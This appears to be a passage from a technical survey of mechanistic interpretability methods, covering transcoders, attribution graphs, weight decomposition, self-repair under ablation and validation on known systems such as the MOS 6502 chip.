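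On this account, a model is fully explained only when leaf annotations cover every node of the graph and composition annotations cover every combination. Merry and colleagues use this to explain why a regression with 10,000 variables is hard to understand even though each coefficient is clear. "All 10,000 contributions add up" is a correct composition annotation, but most readers learn nothing from it about why the model makes a particular prediction. Grouping the variables would help if meaningful groups exist.

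The paper applies the scheme to PREDICT, which estimates the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease and is used in about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices. The explanation has 12 leaf annotations (one for each predictor), four annotations that combine predictors into groups such as demographics, and one for the whole model. According to the whole-model annotation, the contributions add up on a logarithmic scale, so hazard ratios multiply. For example, two independent factors with ratios of 1.5 and 2 give a combined ratio of 3. A reader who knew only the two ratios might have added the extra risks (0.5 and 1) and got 2.5.

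PREDICT is an easy case because its published equation already states how the terms combine. For a trained transformer, researchers would have to discover both the parts and how they combine. Merry and colleagues doubt that this is feasible for dense networks, because even a small one with 336 connections has about 10¹⁰¹ subsets of connections that could be a meaningful piece. But this only rules out trying every subset, and circuit researchers don't search that way. An investigator can use the scheme to identify which claims need testing, but the scheme leaves it to the audience to decide how strict the tests should be.

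Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, are more exact about the standard. In their framework, an explanation assigns a label to each part by its place in the model's structure, and a study of what the part computes must lead to the same label. The label must also be detailed enough to rebuild the part:

distance(what the part computes, what the label lets us rebuild) ≤ ε

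"A mathematical function" is a true label for any part, but it fails this condition because nobody could rebuild the part from it. A distance also avoids the rounding problem in the addition model, since 0.349 and 0.351 are only 0.002 apart. The investigator can measure the distance on ordinary inputs or, for a causal claim, under interventions.

Gauderis and colleagues write that rebuilding every part necessarily recovers the behaviour of the whole. This is true if each rebuilt part matches the original exactly, but small errors can grow as they pass from one part to the next. If each rebuilt part is off by up to 0.01 and each part doubles any difference in its input, the worst-case error is 0.03 after two parts and 10.23 after ten. Their framework therefore also needs a test of the combined explanation.

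Among explanations that are faithful enough, Gauderis and colleagues prefer the shortest, measured in bits. They illustrate this with an invented classifier that names an animal and its colour from 64 input features, charging 8 bits for each parameter and 16 for each box or wire in the diagram:

| Description of the classifier | Boxes and wires | Parameters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block | 3 | 256 | 2,096 bits |
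| Separate outputs for animal and colour, with a shared intermediate part | 10 | 208 | 1,824 bits |
| The same, but colour no longer reads the shared part | 9 | 200 | 1,744 bits |

The last description is the shortest and clearest because it separates the two decisions. It is valid only if the colour output never depends on the connection the description omits. Bits measure how simple the structure is. Gauderis and colleagues treat how easily a person can understand the pieces as a separate, partly subjective consideration. They haven't yet tried the method on a trained network.

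They also describe a choice in designing any replacement. If each new part must match an original part, the explanation can't capture a pattern that runs across several parts. Requiring only the whole to match removes this limit, but a claim about a new part may then no longer refer to any particular part of the original model.

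## Replacing parts of a language model with learned substitutes

Nobody has written a program for every part of a large language model, so researchers train a second network to imitate part of the model in a form that people can read more easily. They then replace the original part with this substitute, run the model, and measure how much its predictions change.

### Three kinds of substitute

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, give the form that the common substitutes share. The substitute takes an activation h and computes:

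z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

output = W_dec z + b_dec

The W's and b's are learned weights, and f never gives a negative number. The entries of z are the features. There are often 32 times as many features as h has entries, or more, but training keeps nearly all of them at zero on any given input. The substitutes differ in what they have to produce:

| Substitute | What it reads | What it has to produce |
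|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | An activation | The same activation |
| Per-layer transcoder | The input of one MLP layer | The output of that MLP layer |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The residual stream at each layer | The output of every MLP layer, to which features from that layer and all earlier ones contribute |

Inserting a sparse autoencoder tests whether later layers can work from the features alone. It doesn't show how the model computed the activation, because the original layers still did that. A transcoder replaces the computation of an MLP layer, so an investigator can trace how one feature affects another.

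A cross-layer transcoder shortens the explanation when several layers repeat the same work. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) found a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row when using per-layer transcoders. A cross-layer transcoder replaced the whole chain with features in the first layer.

### The share of loss recovered

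A language model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Investigators often score a substitute by how much of the damage from ablation it avoids:

loss recovered = (loss with the part ablated − loss with the substitute) / (loss with the part ablated − normal loss)

Suppose a model's normal loss is 2.70, ablating one MLP layer raises it to 3.70, and replacing that layer with the substitute gives a loss of 2.75. The substitute eliminates 95 per cent of the increase caused by ablation.

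Suppose the model has 18 such layers, and the experimenter replaces them all with substitutes that each add 0.05 to the loss. The loss rises from 2.70 to 3.60, so the probability the model gives the right token typically falls by a factor of about 2.5. The score can still be high because it compares the substitutes with ablating all 18 layers, which does far more damage than ablating one. If that ablation raises the loss to 10, the substitutes recover 88 per cent of the increase.

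Even this sum is optimistic, because each substitute was trained on activations from the intact model but in the combined run receives inputs that earlier substitutes have already changed. Errors can therefore build up from layer to layer, as they do in a chain of written programs.

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this combined test on an 18-layer research model. Their largest cross-layer transcoder had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and its average reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent. When it replaced every MLP layer, the top prediction matched the original model's on only 50 per cent of test prompts. The researchers tested only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, so agreement is probably higher on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens.

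A stricter measure is the share of the original model's training compute needed to reach the same loss as the substitute. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed the weights of a small four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The model's loss rose from 2.71 to 3.02 when they ran only the pieces they had judged most important. Guessing evenly among the 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary gives a loss of 10.83, so the pieces keep 96 per cent of the model's improvement over guessing. But the original model had reached a loss of 3.02 after 8 per cent of its training compute. Bushnaq and colleagues cite one other result on this measure, in which a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features, inserted at a single layer of GPT-4, recovered 10 per cent of the training compute.

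### Attribution graphs

A replacement model that changes half of the top predictions can't explain a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a "local replacement model" for one prompt at a time:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its rescaling factors and the output of every MLP layer.
2. Replace the MLP layers with the cross-layer transcoder, but hold the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their recorded values.
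3. At every layer and token position, add a fixed error term equal to the true MLP output minus the transcoder's output.

If an MLP layer writes 10 along some direction and the transcoder writes 8.5, the error term is 1.5. Adding it back makes the local model reproduce the original model's activations and answer exactly. This match is not evidence that the transcoder is accurate, because a transcoder that wrote 0 would match just as well with an error term of 10.

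Holding the attention patterns and rescaling factors fixed makes each feature's total input a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes:

contribution of feature s to feature t = activation of s × weight from s to t

An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows between nodes, which are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible answers. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. The pruned graph typically has 90 per cent fewer nodes and explains about 20 per cent less of the behaviour.

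For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku has separate paths for the final digit and the approximate size of the sum. On the final-digit path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a "6 + 9" feature, which leads to features for sums ending in 5. The two paths come together at features for 95.

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error terms. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features and tokens instead of error terms, with more weight on nodes that influence the answer more. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the answer that traces back to the prompt's tokens. Both ignore whether an influence raises or lowers the answer's score.

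Suppose the answer gets 80 per cent of its input from feature A, A gets 80 per cent from feature B, and B gets 80 per cent from the tokens, with error terms supplying the rest each time. Completeness is 0.80, but the replacement score is 0.80³, or 0.51.

Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for an example prompt that the 18-layer model completes with "telephone":

| Substitute | Completeness | Replacement |
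|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Longer paths could explain most of the difference in replacement scores. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. If each step lost about a fifth of the influence, the scores would be 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40, close to those reported.

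### What the error terms conceal

An error term has arrows leading out of it but none leading in. The graph can show that it influenced the answer, but not what caused it or what information it carried. In one example, a user scrambled the spelling of a request for malware, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features.

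The scores also miss gaps that don't involve error terms, because the local model treats the recorded attention patterns as given. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that the model presumably attended there because "Aunt" came before it. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, but leaves out how the model identified 1945 as correct.

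The graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. A graph of a confident answer doesn't show this suppression unless the investigator suspects it and adds the inactive features by hand.

A wrong label doesn't affect any of these scores, because the local model runs on the features' activations, not their labels. When Ameisen and colleagues labelled the addition features from ordinary text, they mistook a "6 + 9" feature for one that represents any sum ending in 5. They could correct the label by checking the feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. A label such as "harmful request" can't be checked this way, because there is no complete list of inputs to test.

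### Checking a graph on the original model

The local model is built to match the original on its prompt, so the evidence has to come from interventions. The experimenter changes a feature's activation, makes the corresponding change to the original model's MLP outputs, and compares the effects with the graph.

Some of these checks are almost certain to succeed. Suppose the graph has feature A activating B, B activating C, and C raising the score of the answer. Ameisen and colleagues point out that suppressing A will nearly always lower B, because they hold the attention patterns fixed in these experiments too, which makes A's direct effect on B simple arithmetic. The informative results are the changes in C and in the answer.

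In the addition example, the experimenters reversed the sign of the features for a first number ending in 6, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the final digit changed to 8, as if the model had added 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. Both results support separate paths for size and final digit, but the second is evidence against this explanation of how the final digit changes.

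In a broader test on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graph. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. They also made the same change to the local model and to the original, and compared the effects in later layers. One layer later, the two effects had similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the effects.

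Hanna and colleagues released an open-source library, also called circuit-tracer, that other researchers can use to build such graphs and run interventions on models of up to 14 billion parameters. Hanna and colleagues used it to repeat an earlier Anthropic experiment on Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 0.441. The graph contained features for Texas. The researchers multiplied these by −4 and set features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, to 10 times their original value. "Sacramento" became the top answer at 0.303, and "Austin" fell to 0.087.

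The result suggests that the model works out the state before the capital, but multiplying a feature's activation by −4 makes it negative, which no prompt could do. Ameisen and colleagues often needed similarly strong interventions, and suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism. In most cases they also tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. Their case studies are therefore better evidence for which features influence which others than for how strongly they do so at normal activations.

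### Taking apart the weights

Transcoders differ in form from the layers they replace, so they may compute in ways that the original can't. Bushnaq and colleagues, most of them at the interpretability company Goodfire or the research programme MATS, avoid this by decomposing the model's own weights. They write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term UVᵀ is a "subcomponent" that reads the activation along one direction, V, and writes along another, U. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small. The method works on both attention and MLP layers, and a subcomponent can span several attention heads. In the 67-million-parameter model, 24 matrices yielded about 10,000 subcomponents in use, of which an average of 205 mattered at each token.

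A separate network estimates the importance g of each subcomponent at each token, from 0 (removable) to 1 (needed). To test these estimates, the experimenter multiplies each subcomponent by a number m between g and 1:

W′ = m₁U₁V₁ᵀ + m₂U₂V₂ᵀ + …

A subcomponent with g = 1 stays as it is. The experimenter can keep, shrink or remove any subcomponent with g = 0, and the model's output should hardly change whichever combination they pick. Training uses both random combinations and adversarial ones, which an optimiser chooses to change the output as much as possible.

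Allowing any combination of the unimportant parts to be removed makes the test much stricter than removing them all at once. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so the easier test would class both as unimportant, although removing either one alone shifts the score by 5. The easier test would also accept a set of invented parts that each reproduce the model's answer to one training text. The stricter test rejects them because leaving on the parts for other texts changes the answer.

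The loss depends on which parts the experimenter leaves on. The remainder Δ is off in every row but the first:

| What runs | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random combinations | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Subcomponents with g above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Subcomponents with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Adversarial combinations do far more damage. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. Some sets of supposedly unimportant parts are therefore essential to the output.

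Bushnaq and colleagues also compared their decomposition with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once. The decomposition increased the loss less for a given number of active parts. But it had been trained to preserve the model's output, while the transcoders had been trained to reproduce each layer's activations. With matched training objectives, the decomposition no longer had a clear advantage, although it still held up better when the test differed from the training objective.

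The method of Bushnaq and colleagues had a clearer advantage over transcoders in how it divided the model. Larger transcoders tend to split one general feature into many narrow ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original number, the number in use stayed about the same.

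### Six parts or 150

A case study from the same work shows how much the choice of test can change an explanation. After "The princess lost", the small model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched twice for the smallest set of subcomponents that preserves this prediction. The first search only required the set to work with all other subcomponents turned off, while the second also tested it with random and adversarial combinations of them.

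| Set | Everything else off | Random combinations | Adversarial combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 subcomponents, from the easier search | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 subcomponents, from the stricter search | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six parts form two paths that are easy to understand. One carries the information that a princess is female to the word "lost", and the other recognises a verb that is likely to take an object. The six also predict "her" after "The lady lost". An investigator using only an ordinary faithfulness test would probably accept them as the mechanism, but they give "her" a much higher probability than the full model does. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, they leave out the parts that hold back competing predictions.

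In another case, only the adversarial test showed that the model needs a group of layer-1 attention subcomponents to predict ">" after "< u , v". Removing the group from the original model lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing it from the explanation gave a probability of about 1 under the easier test and 0.021 under the adversarial test.

Passing every adversarial test may be too strict a requirement, because an optimiser can combine many tiny, accidental effects of unused parts into a large one that would never occur in practice. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness to require, but suggest basing this on the ablations someone might realistically want to perform. They have applied the method only to a very small language model. Their graphs show how strongly parts influence one another on a prompt, but not the functions that connect them.

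### Same output, different mechanism

A substitute can match a model on every normal input and still work differently. Suppose layer 1 of a model writes a number x along one direction, layer 3 copies it to a second direction, and the answer depends only on the copy. A cross-layer transcoder could have a layer-1 feature that supplies layer 3's output directly. It would give the same answers as the original on normal inputs, but deleting x between the two layers would make only the original lose the answer.

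The Copenhagen example may be a real case of this. In the per-layer version, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforce each other through several layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't contain this mutual reinforcement. Ameisen and colleagues say that the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful to the extent that the original model works this way. But the per-layer transcoders are substitutes too, so their graph isn't enough to establish whether it does.

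Transcoders with more features reconstructed the 18-layer model's activations better, but their responses to interventions matched the original model's slightly less well in direction and clearly less well in size. Better reconstruction on ordinary text therefore didn't bring a closer match in mechanism.

On the other hand, a transcoder has to reproduce the output of every MLP layer over a wide range of text, which leaves it less room to compute differently from the original model than if it only had to match final answers. The correlation of 0.72 and the addition results would also be surprising if the transcoder's features had little to do with how the original model works. This evidence is strongest for effects over a few layers, and it doesn't cover how the model computes its attention patterns.

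Decomposing the weights removes one source of doubt, since any combination of subcomponents is a possible setting of the original network's weights. An investigator can also test a subcomponent's description by editing the model. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a subcomponent that was active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and changed its output direction to that of the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. They had picked an easy case. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects, but they derived the edit from a description of the subcomponent's inputs and outputs, without needing those examples.

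## When other components make up for the one removed

When a test removes or replaces one part of a model, the other parts can still respond to the change. If one of them can do the same job, the model may perform just as well as before, and the investigator may wrongly conclude that the original part was irrelevant.

### Either head or both heads

Suppose heads A and B each write 1 on the France prompt and 0 on the Italy prompt, and the model answers "Paris" if a later layer outputs 1. That layer may output 1 when either head writes 1 (A OR B), or only when both do (A AND B).

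| A | B | A OR B | A AND B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising starts from the top row. Under OR, changing one head to 0 leaves the output at 1, so each head looks useless. Under AND, changing either head takes the output to 0, so each looks responsible for the whole answer. Denoising starts from the bottom row, where restoring one head is enough to return the output to 1 under OR but has no effect under AND. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) therefore recommends denoising to find the components of an OR circuit and noising to find those of an AND circuit.

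The interaction term measures how far the effects of two removals are from adding up:

interaction = effect(A and B) − effect(A) − effect(B)

Each effect is the fall in the output when the experimenter noises those heads. The interaction is the effect of noising both heads minus the effect of noising each one alone. Under OR, it is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, so the heads matter together although neither seems to matter alone. Under AND, it is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. If each head adds its own share, the interaction is 0. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call this case an ADDER in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*.

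| Combination | Noise A | Noise B | Noise both | Interaction | Denoise A alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| ADDER, half each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Chen and colleagues used this pattern to sort the connections in GPT-2 small. They ran automatic circuit searches in both directions and labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising did, and ADDER if both did. On the name task (indirect object identification), the effects of removing connections matched the labels. Removing one OR connection hardly changed the output, removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two, and removing two ADDER connections did clearly more damage than removing one. The OR connections into a component came almost entirely from heads with the same function, while AND connections usually came from heads with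 different functions.

The labels depend on where each search stops. If the noising search keeps many more connections than the denoising search, some ADDER connections will look like AND connections. Chen and colleagues kept about the same number of connections in both searches. This is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't guarantee correct labels.

### The cost of testing combinations

GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Each extra head doubles the number of subsets, so there are about 2 × 10⁴³ in total. Even testing every pair isn't enough, because if any one of three heads can supply the answer, removing two of them changes nothing and all three pairwise interactions are 0.

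A cheaper measurement treats everything that bypasses a component as its partner. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that noising and denoising a component differ by exactly its interaction with this bypass. With the sign used above:

interaction with the rest = denoising effect − noising effect

This gives 1 − 0 = 1 for head A under OR and 0 − 1 = −1 under AND. It takes two patched runs per head, or 288 for all 144 heads on one pair of prompts.

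Noising and denoising can rank a model's heads very differently. For subject–verb agreement, where the clean and corrupted prompts differ in one word, their rankings of the heads in GPT-2 small were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.996). For the name task with three different names in the corrupted prompt, the correlation was 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it was only 0.15. Noising gave the backup name movers low scores because other heads compensated for them. Denoising gave scores near zero to the duplicate token and previous token heads, which need other heads to be active at the same time.

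A component can look useless under both noising and denoising. Suppose the answer is (A OR B) AND C. Noising A changes nothing because B remains, and denoising A changes nothing because C is still missing. A's interaction with the rest is then 0 − 0 = 0, although A and B are redundant. This measurement takes little compute and can reveal an interaction, but it can't rule one out or identify the other component involved.

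### Evidence for self-repair

Wang and colleagues found this problem in 2022, when they removed the name movers from GPT-2 small and other heads compensated. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), Gong, Lu and colleagues report that removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

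*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported the same behaviour in whole layers. When a language model was recalling facts, removing one attention layer increased the effect of another. This is puzzling because no model loses a layer in ordinary use, so it isn't obvious why training would produce this robustness.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair in single heads on ordinary text. They measured each head's direct effect, here the amount that its own output adds to the score of the correct next token. They then replaced the head's output with its value on unrelated text and compared the drop in that score with the direct effect. If the direct effect is 0.5 and the score falls by 0.2, the model has repaired 0.3.

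Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed some repair. The repair was usually incomplete, and it varied so much between tokens that the model sometimes did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single explanation was unlikely and identified two partial causes.

One is normalisation. Before computing the scores, the model divides the final residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to its size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by less and every remaining contribution grows. If S′ is the new factor, the change in the score is:

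change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original score is 15, the head's direct effect of 0.5 is removed, and S/S′ is 1.02. The score changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21 instead of −0.5, so normalisation makes up for 0.29 without any change in later heads or neurons. On the tokens where heads had their largest direct effects, normalisation made up for around 30 per cent of the effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough, partly because they had to cap extreme values.

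The other cause is called anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a score, and a later neuron that responds to the head subtracts 0.7. Removing the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the score falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. Different neurons did this on different prompts.

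### A response that was there all along

In anti-erasure, the later neuron already opposes the head in the intact model. Removing the head reveals this opposition and doesn't switch on a backup mechanism. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair in general works this way. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the total effect on the verdict.

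Removing a neuron can't distinguish a backup that switches on from a component that always responds in proportion, because it gives only one comparison. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the core neuron's signal gradually. They compared each statement with a partner of the opposite truth value and defined a dose:

dose = (new activation − midpoint of the pair) / (half the difference between the pair)

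The difference is the original statement's activation minus its partner's. A dose of 1 leaves the activation alone, 0 removes the information about truth, and −1 gives the partner's activation. If a backup switches on when the signal is lost, its contribution should stay flat and then rise. If it always responds in proportion, the contribution should follow a straight line:

contribution = own + γ × dose

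For example, a neuron with own = −0.5 and γ = −1.5 contributes −2.0 in the intact model and −0.5 at dose 0. The neuron only pushes less against the verdict at dose 0, although the increase of 1.5 looks like repair.

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 had a negative slope, meaning they compensated for a lost signal, and 16 had a positive slope. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the responses at ±0.5 fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

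Different ablations also find different amounts of repair because they apply different doses. If the core neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 4 on the paired false one, setting it to zero gives a dose of (0 − 5) / 1 = −5. This reverses the signal instead of removing it, and pushes it far outside the range the pair produces.

Normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the responses that Ahmad and colleagues checked, much less than in the earlier study. But the experiments differ, because removing a signal often shrinks the residual stream and swapping it for its opposite may not. Ahmad and colleagues claim to have found the only explanation of self-repair, but their evidence is too narrow to show this, since it comes mainly from one task measured at one token. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, three of the ten heads they could test did not follow the line and may work differently.

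### Computing the information again

A model can also recover without backup components if its ordinary later components fetch the information again. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts saying that the time between January and March is the same as the time between May and a month the model has to supply. They overwrote the activation at the last token in one layer, keeping only the part that depended on a chosen combination of months. Later heads could still read the names of the months from earlier positions.

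To measure this recovery, Arora and colleagues also ran the model with only the average activation over all combinations of months, which contains no information about the specific question. Before layer 17 of Llama-3.1-8B, keeping the part that depended on all three months did no better than this average, so any correct answers there were not evidence that the model could use that part. In later layers, keeping it did much better than the average, so the model could use it there.

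The same recovery can hide the effect of an ablation, as it did in the looped model that rebuilt a deleted direction in later passes. An investigator who finds that overwriting information at one layer has no effect should also overwrite it at later layers, or at the positions it comes from.

### Errors that a redundant copy hides

Redundancy also weakens tests that replace components with written explanations. Suppose A and B both detect France, the answer is A OR B, and the false explanation of each is that it always outputs 0.

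| What the tester replaces | Output on the France prompt |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 OR 1 = 1 |
| A only | 0 OR 1 = 1 |
| B only | 1 OR 0 = 1 |
| A and B | 0 OR 0 = 0 |

Both explanations pass component replaceability because the real copy compensates for the false one. Component equivalence, which compares the intermediate values directly, would detect this error unless the map from activations to symbols were also wrong.

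Palumbo and colleagues recognise the problem and propose a further axiom for networks with parallel parts, which requires the explanation to hold whichever set of components the tester replaces together. They call the formulation preliminary and say that nobody can evaluate it efficiently as it stands. Even 10 components have 1,024 sets to test. Merging the redundant components into one would avoid the problem, but then the tester could no longer check each one separately.

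Testing random sets of components is a practical compromise. If each component has a 50 per cent chance of being in a set, a given pair is in a quarter of the sets on average, and the chance that 20 sets all miss it is only 0.3 per cent (0.75²⁰). Larger groups need more tests. If five components perform the same function, there is still about a 4 per cent chance that none of 100 random sets contains all five. Replacing half of the components at once also combines many small errors, so finding the cause of a failure requires tests on smaller sets.

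### Searching for backups

Denoising can find a redundant head only if the head is active on the clean prompt. A backup that is silent there has no useful activation to copy. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly silent backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in its activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone. The search therefore has to take place after the main components are gone:

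1. Test each component in both directions, and note any large difference between the results.
2. Group components that passed the same modular test, such as all heads that copy names, and remove each group together.
3. With the group removed, measure the effect of also removing each remaining component. Rank these components by how much their effects have grown since the intact run.
4. Remove the group again, but hold the highest-ranked candidates at their outputs from the intact run. If the metric falls further than it did before, they were compensating.
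5. Repeat the search after removing other groups of the same size that do similar damage at similar depths, and again with the normalisation factors fixed.
6. Add the confirmed backups to the group and search again, until no candidate grows more than in the control searches.

Steps 3 to 5 follow the method of Gong and colleagues. After removing the three name movers from GPT-2 small, they needed 284 runs to test the 141 candidate heads, two for each head plus two shared reference runs. They ranked the heads by how much each one's effect grew after the removal, which identified the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.941. The AUROC was 0.758 when they ranked heads by their effect after the removal without subtracting the earlier effect, and at most 0.665 when they used only the intact model. When they removed other groups of three heads matched for damage and depth, the ranking no longer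 identified the backups (AUROC 0.40). Holding the normalisation factors fixed raised the original AUROC from 0.941 to 0.983, so normalisation didn't produce the original result.

These scores are partly circular, because researchers first identified the backups by a similar change after removing the name movers. The freezing experiment is better evidence. Holding the top eight candidates at their intact outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads, though the random result varied widely. On twelve tests covering four kinds of head, growth had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with the repair that freezing revealed. The ranking helps choose candidates, but they still need to be confirmed in step 4.

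### Reporting a null result

"Head H has no effect" leaves out too much to be useful. A report should give the size of the effect with its uncertainty, the replacement value, the layers and positions, the results in both directions, and the groups that the investigator removed together. For example:

"Resampling H at the last token lowered the Paris–Rome difference by 0.05 on 500 prompts (95 per cent interval 0.01 to 0.09). Copying H into the Italy prompt closed 40 per cent of the gap. Removing H together with three other country heads lowered the difference by 1.9, compared with 0.6 when we removed those three alone. We did not test larger groups."

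These invented results show that the model hardly needs H while the other heads are intact, but that H can supply the country and matters more once the others are gone. An experimenter who tested only the first removal could conclude that the model can do without H, but would not know whether the model normally uses it.

Removing a single component is still informative despite self-repair. Rushing and Nanda point out that repair is usually partial and that a few components matter far more than the rest, so the most important ones should still stand out. Investigators are most likely to misclassify components near the cutoff for importance.

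### Whether a backup belongs to the mechanism

*The Hydra Effect* leaves open whether the layer that acts in the intact network or the circuits that compensate for its removal should be held responsible for an answer. A claim about which components the model relies on depends on what happens in the intact run. By that standard, a head that does nothing until another head fails is outside the mechanism, as is the process proposed to maintain memories when PKMζ is missing. Gong and colleagues want a causal explanation to include such heads because it should also cover what happens under intervention. Someone who plans to edit the model or disable part of it needs that broader explanation.

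But a small effect from removing A doesn't show that the other head, B, is a silent backup. The investigator has to compare B's contribution before and after the removal:

| B in the intact model | B after the removal of A | Part of the intact mechanism? |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the answer as A does | Continues as before | Yes, although the model can do without either one |
| Contributes nothing | Starts to support the answer | No, on these prompts |
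| Opposes the answer | Opposes it less | Yes, as a brake |

The backup name movers don't fit neatly into one row. As a group, they contributed 0.57 to the logit difference before the name movers were removed, so at least some of them were already active. Rushing and Nanda also report that on more general text, backup heads sometimes move names in the intact model. The same head can therefore act only as a backup on some prompts but help move names in the intact model on others.

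## Trying the tests on systems whose mechanism is known

When researchers find a circuit in a language model, they have no known answer to check it against, so the test they used may make mistakes that nobody notices. To measure how often the test is wrong, they run it on a system whose mechanism they already know. They then count the parts of the mechanism that the test misses and the parts it wrongly includes.

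In a network with 1,000 connections, 50 of which form the known circuit, a test might report 60 connections, 40 of them correctly. It has then missed 10 of the 50 true connections (20 per cent) and accepted 20 of the other 950 (2.1 per cent). A third of the reported circuit is wrong, even though the test rejected nearly every irrelevant connection. Many methods only rank the connections, so researchers use AUROC to score how well the ranking separates true connections from the rest.

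### Lesions in a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a chip that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, which has 3,510 transistors. One method was the lesion study, neuroscience's version of ablation. They removed each transistor in turn and checked whether the chip could still boot the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

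Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. A few of these seemed to be "Donkey Kong transistors", which the chip needed only for that game.

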